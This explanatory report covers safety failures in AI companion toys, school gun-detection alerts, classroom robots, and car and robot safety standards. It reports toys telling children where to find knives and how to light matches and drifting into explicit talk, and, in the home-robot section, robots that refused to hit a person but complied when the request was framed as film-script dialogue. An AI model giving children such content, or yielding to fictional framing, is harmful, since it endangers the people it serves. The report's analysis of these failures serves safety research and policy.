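Murray and colleagues concluded that at least three of the four toys they bought seemed to rely partly on some version of ChatGPT. If so, the differences between those toys came largely from the rest of each toy's design. The table summarizes what is known about the relevant cases.

| Toy and year | Chatbot | Known safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma, 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4o by default | Push-to-talk; no usage reports for parents | Explicit in long conversations; gave places to find knives |
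| Kumma, 2025 | Mistral Large, chosen by the user | The same toy | Step-by-step instructions for lighting a match |
| Grok, 2025 | Not stated; Curio lists OpenAI and Perplexity among its service providers | Refusals and changes of subject; full transcripts for parents | Held its limits for the most part, even in long conversations |
| Miko 3, 2025 | Not stated | Little memory between questions; parents can block up to 15 words or phrases | No long conversations to drift; gave places to find matches |
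| Kumma, 2026 | Not established | Changes after a safety audit | Cut off unsuitable conversations, even long ones |

Kumma and Grok make the most useful comparison. Both companies use OpenAI's technology, and both toys held long conversations, but only Kumma became explicit. This suggests that the maker's instructions and filters matter a great deal. The comparison doesn't prove it, because Curio does not disclose which model Grok uses, and a newer version of ChatGPT might have behaved better even without those instructions and filters.

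The two versions of Kumma come closer to an experiment, because the toy stayed the same and only the model changed. Both gave a child information about dangerous objects, so switching models did not fix the problem. A proper comparison would ask both models the same questions many times.

FoloToy's repair of its bear, Kumma, is the best-documented change to a single AI toy. After PIRG published its findings in November 2025, FoloToy withdrew the bear and ran a safety audit, and OpenAI suspended the company for breaking its rules. Within weeks Kumma was back on sale, and it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sex. It still did well in PIRG's tests a year later. But the suspension may have led FoloToy to change the model as well as the safeguards, so we can't attribute the improvement to either one.

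Researchers could settle the question with little work by running the same scripted 40-minute conversations on one chatbot with no safeguards, with instructions, with a separate filter and with a short memory, then repeating the tests on a second chatbot. PIRG built its simulated bears in less than 15 minutes, so the hardest part would be writing conversations that resemble a child's.

Some safeguards worked in an app but not in the toy. When PIRG's researchers paid for Miko's subscription and set a daily limit of 30 minutes, the robot kept running, because the limit applied only to activities in the phone app. The app also reported 19 minutes of use in a week when they had used the robot for over an hour. In the later Common Sense Media test, transcripts often left out words or whole sentences. A parent who relied on these records would have been misled about what the child heard. Miko has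 since added a switch that turns off the chatbot but keeps the preloaded games and stories, and it is much easier to check that this switch works.

### Recordings and cameras

A toy can also harm a child by exposing what it records, even if its chatbot's replies are safe. In 2017 the security researcher Troy Hunt reported that the maker of CloudPets, stuffed animals that passed voice messages between children and their families, had left a customer database open on the internet. The database covered more than 800,000 accounts and gave access to about two million recordings. CloudPets had no language model, and a password would have prevented the exposure. Mattel had earlier withdrawn Hello Barbie, a talking doll with scripted replies, after a public backlash over hacking and privacy.

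Chatbots increase the privacy risks of toys because children tell them more. Murray and colleagues note that a child who regards the toy as a friend may confide in it without realising that a company receives what they say. One expert they cite says three seconds of speech are enough to clone a voice, which scammers could use to convince parents that their child is in trouble.

Toy makers apply ordinary privacy safeguards unevenly. FoloToy's Kumma records only while somebody presses its paw, but its set-up used an unsecured wireless hotspot, and the researchers found no policy on what the company does with the data. Curio says it deletes audio at once and keeps transcripts for 90 days, but its rocket listens whenever it is on and sometimes joined in the researchers' conversations. Miko's policy allows the company to store biometric data, such as face scans, for up to three years. In 2026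 the Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet, unexpectedly photographed a researcher even in Minor Mode, which its maker claims prevents new photos.

### Bans, approvals and the case against them

California has banned the manufacture and sale of toys with companion chatbots for children under 16 for four years from 1 January 2027. New York has passed a five-year ban that takes effect 90 days after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, Common Dreams reports. Companies that break New York's law face fines of up to $15,000 a day, according to TechRadar's *'There are toys out there that could be harmful to your children'*.

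Hinduja argued against such bans in August 2026, while California's bill was still before the legislature. His main objection is that a ban stops the research it is meant to allow time for, because nobody can study a year of ordinary use if no family can buy the toy. He also argues that a ban removes the incentive to be careful, because it treats a company that keeps transcripts for parents and deletes them after 90 days the same as one that does neither. He adds that a ban still leaves children with the chatbots on their phones. He cites Kumma as evidence that public testing works without a ban.

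The Kumma and Miko 3 cases support his argument, but Alilo's bunny failed in the same way two years running despite the publicity. Public testing also covers few products. A coalition of more than 155 child safety groups and experts counted over 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site in November 2026, and PIRG tested seven. The research argument is stronger for long-term effects than for content, because testers can check content in a laboratory without selling the toy to anyone. Researchers could still study long-term effects in families who live in other states or already own a toy. Parents would probably lose little from a ban, since a poll by Common Sense Media (2026) found that only 22% wanted AI toys to be companions and 56% explicitly did not.

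Since December 2026, brands have needed Amazon's permission to sell AI toys on its site, a requirement it otherwise reserves for products such as fire extinguishers and life jackets. Infobae reports that sellers may be able to qualify through independent testing, continuing checks or liability insurance. Insurance would pay a family after something went wrong but would not by itself make the toy safer. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) lists Miko, Curio, Alilo and GoLabs among the brands removed. Because the rule is not a ban, brands that meet Amazon's requirements could return.

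A chatbot is harder to approve than a fire extinguisher because it can change after the test. A toy's maker can change its model, instructions or filter on a remote server overnight, and Kumma let its owner choose a different model. Amazon would have to repeat its tests after each change, including the long conversations in which the worst failures appeared. The children's advocacy group Fairplay has asked Amazon to make the process public.

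The European Union adopted a new toy safety regulation in 2025 that requires makers to consider risks to children's mental health, but most of its rules do not apply until 2030. In October 2026, the United Kingdom closed a consultation on updating its own rules. Both approaches depend on regulators being able to find the manufacturer. The BBC tried repeatedly but could not establish who made one of the toys it examined, which was sold under the name Doubao.

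## AI devices in schools: weapon detection and classroom robots

Most AI devices in schools are sensors that cannot move, but they can still cause physical harm because people act on their alerts, some of whom carry guns. The public evidence on weapon detection consists mainly of incident reports, a state investigation, a consumer protection case and a few figures from school districts. There is much less evidence on classroom robots.

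### From the camera to the police

Companies such as Omnilert and ZeroEyes sell software that looks for guns in the footage from a school's existing security cameras. It usually works like this:

1. An image model scans the video. Omnilert says one ordinary graphics card can process 55 camera streams at 15 frames a second.
2. The model scores anything that resembles a gun, and the software raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer guns but raises more false alarms.
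3. A person looks at the image. ZeroEyes uses its own analysts, many of them former soldiers or police officers. Omnilert's customers can use the company's staff, their own, or both.
4. If the reviewer thinks the gun may be real, the alert goes to the school or the police. The system can also lock doors and sound alarms.

Omnilert claims that its reviewers can verify a detection in as little as three seconds. The school district in Baltimore County, Maryland, has used the software since 2023. After the company's review, trained staff in the district's safety office validate or cancel each alert, and only they are supposed to notify the police. Principals and other staff receive the same alerts for information.

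In school weapon detection, an image model identifies possible weapons, and the safety architecture consists of the alert threshold, the reviewers and the rules about who may call the police.

### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen had been eating crisps and was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. Omnilert issued an alert at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two district safety officials and a police liaison had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

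Police pointed guns at Allen, made him kneel and handcuffed him. Four students sued the company, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026. They allege that officers handcuffed and searched all four of them (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*).

The first mistake was the model's false alert. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* reports that Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colours on the packet and the way Allen held it. Maryland's inspector general for education concluded that the position and angle of his hand had triggered the alert, rather than the packet alone. Omnilert's staff then passed the image on. The company says its system is meant to flag anything that could be a firearm, so one false alarm is not evidence that the model performed worse than designed.

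The district's reviewers corrected the error within two minutes, but communication then failed. The Baltimore Banner reports that, according to the inspector general, the principal opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image, which on a phone can hide a later message that cancels the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police. Neither the principal nor the police confirmed the alert's status with the safety office before armed officers went in. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department.

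The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages and train staff twice a year. The district retrained its administrators and police partners that November. Training helps, but it relies on a frightened principal remembering a procedure. A link that stopped showing the image once a reviewer had cancelled the alert would work even if the principal forgot. Omnilert told TMZ that a cancelled alert needs to stay cancelled (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026).

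Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias and noted that the software analyzes moving objects and does not consider race. That is limited evidence against bias, because a model that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes with dark skin or in poor light. Testing for this would require comparing false alarms per sighting for pupils of different skin tones.

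### The clarinet

On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes' weapon-detection software flagged a pupil at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. According to the police report described in WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025), he was wearing camouflage and a tactical vest for a themed dress-up day and holding a clarinet like a shouldered rifle. The school locked down, and an officer searched the classrooms. Dispatchers then looked at the image more closely and told the officer that the suspected rifle might be an instrument. The officer found the boy with other pupils in the band room.

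Here the review failed to stop the false alarm, but the damage was limited because the correction reached the officer before he reached the boy. ZeroEyes denies that anyone made a mistake. Its co-founder Sam Alaimo said in The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) that sending police was better than not sending them. The superintendent also said the system had worked as intended. Anyone shown a blurred image of a figure in camouflage aiming a long object at a door might have made the same choice.

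Reviewers face pressure both to confirm alarms and to dismiss them. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union argues that a person who hears from a computer that there is a gun, and that seconds count, will tend to confirm it. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warns of alarm fatigue, in which people who see too many false alarms stop taking alarms seriously. ZeroEyes wants its reviewers to lean towards raising the alarm, which is reasonable only if enough alarms are real. The company says it has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but it has published little about its false alarms.

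### Missed weapons and the Evolv case

Detectors can also miss a real weapon. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed a 16-year-old girl, Josselin Corea Escalante, at Antioch High School in Nashville. The school had Omnilert's software, but according to Futurism, the company's chief executive said the cameras never had a view of the gun. If so, a better image model would not have helped. An injured student sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging among other things that the company had not adequately disclosed the system's limits. No court has ruled on that claim.

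The best-documented case about detection rates involves Evolv, a Massachusetts company that sells walk-through scanners that use AI to tell weapons from everyday objects. About half its business is with schools. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv of falsely claiming that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. The FTC alleged that a school's scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. After the school raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%, double the earlier rate according to Gizmodo.

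Evolv later offered a setting meant to catch more knives but acknowledged that the setting would still miss some and raise more false alarms. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts and have staff divert harmless items by hand. The company settled without a trial, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement bars Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy and lets certain schools cancel their contracts, but it does not require the scanners to meet a specific detection rate.

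Later figures suggest that false alarms remain common. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, Evolv scanners in 27 Baltimore City high schools handle 14,000 entries each morning, and about 30% set off an alert. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, or 756,000 in a 180-day school year. The district found no weapons in one full school year and one BB gun in part of the next.

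School officials called the scanners a deterrent, but the figures would be the same if pupils had never brought many weapons or if the scanners had missed them. Schools can't calculate a detection rate, the share of weapons present that the scanners find, because they don't know how many weapons were present. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) says one district's system identified six real firearms, which shows that detectors can find guns but doesn't give a detection rate. Researchers could estimate one by having staff carry replica guns past the cameras on days when the school is empty, though the estimate would be too high if crowds normally block the view.

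### Why almost every alarm is false

Like the crisis detector in a talking toy, even an excellent gun detector produces mostly false alarms, because real guns are so rare in schools. Baltimore County has about 110,000 pupils. If its cameras record a million sightings of people on each of 180 school days, that makes 180 million sightings a year. This counts a whole walk past a camera as one sighting, since neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. If a gun is visible in two of those sightings, and the software detects 90% of visible guns and mistakes a harmless sighting for a gun once in 100,000, it would raise about 1,800 false alarms a year and about two correct ones.

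false alarms per year = 180,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1,800

real guns detected per year = 2 × 0.9 = 1.8

share of alerts that are real = 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 1,800) ≈ 0.1%

The weapon detection software correctly dismisses 99.999% of harmless sightings, yet 999 in 1,000 alerts are false. For half the alerts to be real, it could wrongly flag only one in 100 million harmless sightings, a rate 1,000 times lower. Raising the alert threshold might bring it closer to that rate, but the software would then miss more real guns.

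Thousands of alerts reached the district's staff between November 2023 and November 2025, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Matthews notes that some of the rest involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, and so were not plain errors. Omnilert's monitoring had already filtered out 96% of the software's detections before staff received any alerts. If 3,000 alerts reached the district, the software flagged about 75,000 objects, or around 200 per school day.

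The students allege in their lawsuit that the software gave the Kenwood image a 90% probability of showing a firearm. The score depends on the images that developers used to train and adjust the model. If guns were common in those images, a 90% score could be accurate for them but wrong nearly every time in a school, where guns are rare. A principal who sees "90%" on a phone has no way to correct for that difference.

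### What the reviewers change

Suppose a company reviewer dismisses 96% of the false alarms, as Omnilert's monitoring did, and a district reviewer dismisses 99% of those that remain. Each forwards 95% of the alerts for real guns.

| Stage | False alarms per year | Real guns per year | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 1,800 | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| After the company's review | 72 | 1.7 | 2.3% |
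| After the district's review | 0.7 | 1.6 | 69% |

Two reviews make a useless alarm accurate enough for police to reasonably act on, but the reviewers also dismiss about one in ten of the guns that the software detected. The last row is probably optimistic, because the images that fool the first reviewer are the ones that look most like guns. If the district's reviewers dismissed only 80% of these images, about 14 false alarms a year would reach the police and only one alert in ten would be real.

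The calculation assumes that nobody acts on an alert before the second review or after a cancellation. Suppose instead that 15 people receive each alert, as at Kenwood, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of acting on a cancelled alert. Police would then respond to about 1.5% of the 71 cancelled alerts, or roughly one a year. That is more than the 0.7 false alarms that the reviewers let through, so sending alerts only to the reviewers would prevent more wrongful police responses than making the second reviewer perfect. A model that raised a tenth as many false alarms would reduce both kinds of error, but its remaining mistakes might be harder for a person to spot.

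Review also takes time. At Kenwood it took up to two minutes, and the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report. If there had been a real gunman, waiting for the review would have lengthened the response by as much as a third. As a compromise, staff could lock doors as soon as the first reviewer confirms an image, while the police wait for the second reviewer. A needless lockdown still frightens children, as in Oviedo, but it doesn't lead to police pointing guns at anyone.

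Evolv's scanners raise false alarms far more often than this hypothetical camera system, but a false alarm from a scanner usually leads only to a bag search at the door. The harm from a false alarm therefore depends mostly on how people respond to it.

### Robots in classrooms

There is little public evidence about the safety of classroom robots. Researchers have tried small humanoids with pupils from nursery to secondary age, mostly to find out whether children learn from them or pay attention. These studies seldom count injuries or near misses. In some, a researcher secretly controls the robot, so a trouble-free lesson is weak evidence that an AI model would control it safely.

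A small robot's physical limits do most to protect the children. A 5 kg robot moving at 0.3 metres per second carries about 0.2 joules of kinetic energy, too little to hurt anyone in a collision. But if it falls off a 75 cm desk, it releases about 37 joules, more than a 30 kg humanoid carries at walking pace. Keeping the robot on the floor would remove that hazard more reliably than improving its software, although pupils could then trip over it. Trapped fingers and damaged batteries would still be hazards.

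The teacher is the main supervisor but can't watch the robot all the time. A teacher who divided a 50-minute lesson among 25 pupils would have two minutes for each, so a robot working with one child would be unsupervised for most of the lesson. A robot that needs someone ready to intervene at any moment would require a second adult in the room. A robot that only talks needs less physical supervision, but it can give unsuitable answers, as AI toys do, and several children may hear them.

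Software can check what a classroom robot says. Ramnauth and colleagues showed that one such checker, the Grounded Observer, can work in public schools, but they did not show how many harmful replies it would miss in a year of lessons.

A classroom robot with a camera and microphone also records children who aren't using it, including any whose parents have refused permission. A hold-to-talk button would limit the sound the robot picks up. Turning the camera off would protect the other pupils' privacy, but the robot might then fail to detect a child in its way.

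As with home robots, nobody has the usage and accident figures needed to calculate an injury rate for classroom robots, and a small trial can't make up for the missing data. If 30 pupils each have ten sessions and nobody is hurt, the rule of three shows only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one session in 100 causes an injury. At that upper limit, a class of 25 with one session each per week would have about one injury a month.

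## What standards and laws require of the system around the model

Engineers and lawmakers have to decide which machines are acceptable even when no injury rate is available. Their standards and laws record professional judgement about what makes a machine safe. That judgement is weaker evidence than a crash rate, because a committee can agree on a requirement that nobody has tested, and manufacturers help write many standards. Most of these documents specify safeguards in much more detail than they specify how skilled the model must be.

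A standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding. The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Document | What it covers | Status | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in a car's electronics and software | In use, voluntary | Safeguards |
| ISO 21448 | Cars that misjudge a scene although nothing is broken | In use, voluntary | Mostly the model |
| UL 4600 | The written safety argument for an autonomous vehicle | In use, voluntary | Both |
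| UN rules on automated driving | Driverless cars | Adopted June 2026, expected to take effect in January 2027 | Both |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots, including those in homes | 2014 edition in force; revision awaiting approval in June 2026 | Mostly safeguards |
| ISO 25785-1 | Robots that must keep their balance, in workplaces only | Committee draft in June 2026 | Balance and falls; details not final |
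| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Mostly safeguards |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | AI in sensitive uses, and AI on which a product's safety depends | Apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Both |

### Faults and misjudgements in cars

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, or protection against faulty electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability, and the ratings determine how strictly they must develop the parts involved. A fault that turns the steering at motorway speed could cause fatal injuries, and the driver could do little to prevent them, so the steering falls into the strictest class. The target for that class is fewer than one dangerous hardware failure per 100 million hours.

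A car can also be dangerous when every part works as designed. In the Cruise crash, for example, investigators identified no hardware or software fault. ISO 21448 covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers then reduce the known hazards, for instance by improving the model or restricting where the car drives. They also test for unknown hazards, though no test can show that they have found them all.

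Exponent (2026), the consultancy that investigated the Cruise crash, recommends using both approaches and adding a third for problems specific to AI, such as biased training data and variable behaviour. It cautions that traditional functional safety may not fully cover systems that behave differently in similar situations.

UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The standard lists the topics the argument must cover but sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no sensors. A company could therefore rely on a strong model with few safeguards or a weaker model with many, if it could defend the choice to an independent assessor. The risk is that a well-written argument can rest on weak evidence.

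### The UN rules and the question of fallback

The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for driverless cars on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, members approved identical texts under two separate agreements, with support from the United States, China, the EU, Japan and Britain, and a UN official expects them to take effect in January 2027. That date fits the usual procedure, which gives countries six months to object to a new UN regulation (European Commission, 2025).

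Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system, and their simulators must meet credibility criteria, UN News (2026) reports. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the other main requirements: simulated, track and road tests, a safety case for the entire driving task, and monitoring after launch. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

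The rules set a safety objective and leave the engineering to the manufacturer, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vendor AUTOCRYPT. A carmaker could in principle comply with a single end-to-end network or with a network behind a separate validation layer like Waymo's. Regulators have therefore left the dispute in the first section to be decided by the evidence in each safety case, which two assessors might judge differently. A fixed test would be easier to apply, but a developer could train a model to pass it.

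The vote alone does not change American law. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that each country brings the global version into force through its own procedure. Federal regulators have so far relied mostly on crash reports, investigations and recalls, while states decide whether driverless cars may operate. Arizona, for example, requires a driverless car to reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails.

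The UN text calls this state a "mitigated risk condition" (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139*, 2026). The new name is more accurate because, as Koopman complained after the Cruise crash, a minimal risk condition need not minimise risk. But in April 2026 the engineering body SAE pointed out that the draft did not require companies to report when a car reached this state but stopped somewhere unsafe, or came into conflict with other road users on the way (GlobalAutoRegs, *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC*, 2026). Waymo's taxis stopped in the road during the San Francisco power cut, so they might not have counted as fallback failures. Cruise would presumably have had to report its collision anyway, but it might not have had to report the faulty decision to pull over.

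The May proposal also required cars to save camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. The Cruise taxi came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact, so such a recording would have ended while the car was still moving with the woman under it.

The human can also be the fallback. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group asked for clarification of what happens when somebody switches the driving system off. GlobalAutoRegs reports that they want certain systems to hand over control only after confirming that the person is available to drive. Without this check, a half-asleep passenger could become the driver by pressing a button.

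### Standards for home robots

ISO 13482 is the main safety standard for service robots. The edition in force dates from 2014, years before robots used large language models. ISO registered a revised text for formal approval in July 2025 and still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026.

A draft of the revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), sets out the same steps for most hazards, including power failure, tipping over while carrying a load, and people not noticing the robot. The maker should first design the hazard out, then add safeguards, then warn the user, and finally verify the result. The draft also adds clauses on cybersecurity and data protection, and a footnote tells makers to consider whether the body measurements and approach speeds in other standards suit children and elderly people.

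The section on "autonomous decisions and actions", which covers the model's own choices, is about one page long. A 17-page annex sets out how reliable safety functions such as stopping and limiting speed must be. Page counts are a crude measure, but engineers know far more about how to specify a reliable stop than a good decision.

The draft does not apply to robot toys, robot lawn mowers, cleaning robots that have their own standards, or robots travelling faster than 20 km/h. 1X lists a top running speed of 6.2 metres per second (about 22 km/h) for NEO, so it might have to lower that speed for NEO to fall within the standard.

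The draft standard ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need power to stay balanced, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It leaves out household robots and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. Novanta, which supplies robot parts and sits on the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. Home humanoids may therefore be on sale well before the first standard devoted to balance is finished, and that standard won't cover them. ISO is also drafting *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which sets requirements common to industrial and service robots, but it had only reached the working-draft stage in April 2026.

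One recent standard measures walking robots' skill at handling stairs, slopes and obstacles, perceiving their surroundings and understanding tasks, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in September 2026. A robot could score highly on these tests and still have no independent way to stop.

### How EU law classifies the AI in a machine

The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, covers software, autonomous systems and cybersecurity as well as mechanical hazards. A machine that used AI to protect people would also have faced the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, accuracy, human oversight and monitoring after sale. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed this overlap in July 2026, and the European Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

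For about 18 months, a new home robot may have to meet the general machinery rules but no AI-specific ones. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that follows occupational safety, says that the general safety requirements still apply in full during this period and that the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes.

The same law postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties because the technical standards were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as identifying people by their faces, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A school camera that recognises pupils would fall into the first group, but one that detects only guns may not.

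The definition of "safety component" matters most for comparing the model with its safeguards. It includes any part intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and any part whose failure endangers them. An AI system that watches for people near a robot clearly qualifies. The vision-language-action model that moves the arm is harder to classify. According to the law's introduction, AI meant only for automation or convenience does not perform a safety function, which suggests that a laundry-folding model is exempt. But if its mistakes could injure somebody, the second half of the definition seems to include it.

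The Machinery Regulation gives makers a reason to keep machine learning out of their safeguards. It requires an outside body to assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning, but a conventional stopping circuit on the same robot would not trigger that requirement. The rule favours designs like Reichwein's, in which the layer that blocks actions does not interpret context, and discourages context-aware safeguards that could recognise a knife near a child.

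### A safety case for a kitchen arm

The example below is a countertop robot arm that puts away dishes. The figures are illustrative, but the steps follow the functional-safety approach in the draft of ISO 13482.

1. **The claim.** The arm will not injure anyone by striking them during normal use.
2. **The hazard.** The arm moves at 1 m/s and could hit a child who reaches across the counter.
3. **The safety function.** The arm slows to 0.25 m/s before anyone can touch it. If the sensor and controller take 0.1 seconds to react and the arm slows by 5 m/s², this takes 0.25 seconds, during which the arm travels about 0.2 m. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 0.5 m in that time, so the arm must detect the hand at least 0.7 m away.
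4. **The required reliability.** The maker rates how bad the injury would be, how often people are within reach and whether they could get out of the way. In a kitchen, people are nearby every day. The general machinery standard, ISO 13849, then gives the following performance levels.

| Worst likely injury | An adult who can step back | A small child who cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Serious (bare metal arm) | PL d: at most 1 dangerous failure per million hours | PL e: at most 0.1 |
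| Bruise (light, padded arm) | PL b: at most 10 | PL c: at most 3 |

5. **The evidence.** The maker pads the arm, which lowers the requirement for homes with children from PL e to PL c and so permits 30 times as many failures. It adds up the failure rates of the distance sensor, the controller and the motor cut-off, say 1, 0.5 and 0.5 per million hours. The total of 2 is below the limit of 3. The maker also measures the slowing time with different loads and deliberately introduces faults to check that the arm stops.

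The argument so far holds no matter what commands the model sends to the arm. But a simple distance sensor reacts to plates and cupboards as well as hands, so on a crowded counter the arm would move slowly nearly all the time. The maker would prefer a camera and a learned model that can tell a hand from a plate.

A learned model does not fit into step 5, because it has no component failure rate to add. The maker could try to calculate one from the model's mistakes. Suppose people come within range 25 times per working hour and the model misses one approach in 10,000. The safety function then fails 2,500 times per million hours, about 800 times the limit. Most of those failures would hurt nobody, but the PL c limit still applies to them. To meet the limit, the model could miss no more than about one approach in eight million. By the rule of three, showing this would take 25 million staged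 approaches without a miss, in a fair sample of kitchens, and the maker would have to repeat them after retraining.

A cheaper option for the maker is to limit the arm to 0.25 m/s at all times. A speed sensor and a simple controller can enforce this limit, so the safety case no longer depends on detecting people. However, ten minutes of arm movement would then take 40.

Even the slow, padded arm could set a mug of boiling tea at the edge of the counter, within a toddler's reach, while every safety function worked and the claim about striking people remained true. The reliability bands don't cover such semantic hazards, so the maker has to forbid hot drinks or present separate evidence about the model's judgement, such as benchmark results.

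### Do home robots fall between the rules?

Ingold (2026), in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, argues that existing rules each cover only part of a home robot, using the example of a company preparing to sell one in the United States. Consumer product rules are written for products that stay much the same after they leave the factory, but a robot's software keeps changing, and the federal consumer safety agency has not finalised a mandatory standard for AI robots. The children's privacy rule requires a parent's consent before a company collects data from a child under 13, but a robot can't always tell a child's face from an adult's. If the robot injures somebody, the blame could fall on the hardware maker, the model's developer, the company that combined the two, or an owner who gave a vague command.

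Ingold says that ISO updated its home-robot standard in 2025, but ISO's listing shows that the revision was still unapproved a year later. The edition in force is therefore older than he thought, which strengthens his criticism.

Barez objects to borrowing from vehicle rules for home robots. Cars follow traffic laws on mapped roads, and developers can test them in millions of hours of simulation, but a kitchen has no such structure. He also describes tests in which robots refused a direct order to hit a person but accepted dangerous requests that the researchers presented as dialogue for a film script. Standards usually require makers to consider foreseeable misuse, and a maker could hardly claim that this trick was unforeseeable after results like these were published.

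Exponent replies that the methods transfer even if the rules do not. A robot maker can define where its product may work, test the edges of that domain and enforce limits on speed and force, as carmakers do. Exponent sells this kind of advice, and its examples come mostly from warehouses, hospitals and heavy machinery. Waymo can keep its cars off flooded roads, but 1X cannot choose its customers' kitchens or keep toddlers out of them, so the method needs adapting for homes. Because 1X can choose its robot's tasks, a home robot's operational design domain is probably more useful as a list of permitted jobs than as a list of places. 1X's ban on cooking is an early example.

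The gap is also narrower in Europe than in the United States. The draft of ISO 13482 has an annex linking it to the Machinery Regulation, and by August 2028 that regulation must include duties on monitoring and incident reporting. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, so an injured person must prove that a defect caused the harm but not that the maker was negligent. The Machinery Regulation may not cover some home robots, however, because it exempts household appliances that fall under EU electrical or radio equipment law, and a humanoid that folds laundry could arguably be an appliance.

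Ingold proposes sorting robots into four tiers by physical ability and autonomy, with humanoids in care settings at the top. He admits that the boundaries would seem arbitrary. A bigger weakness is that the tiers account only for harm a device can do by moving, and miss harm people do when they act on what it tells them. Smart speakers and fixed cameras are in the lowest tier, which would probably also include talking toys and school gun detectors. Yet in Baltimore County, a false alert from a fixed camera led police to point guns at a pupil.

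He also suggests borrowing from medical device regulation, where makers can get approval in advance for specified kinds of software update, which would spare them a new assessment every month. But this approach works only if the maker can predict what an update will change, and Waymo did not foresee that its August 2025 release would lead cars to pass stopped school buses.

Research may not fill the gaps soon. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies from 2021 to 2025. Most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and handling falls, while fewer covered cybersecurity, standards, or social and ethical questions. The review also found that key safety standards lag behind the technology. The number of papers on a subject does not show how much more work it needs, but cybersecurity for connected home robots seems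 to get too little attention, because an intruder who gained full control could disable all of a robot's software safeguards at once.
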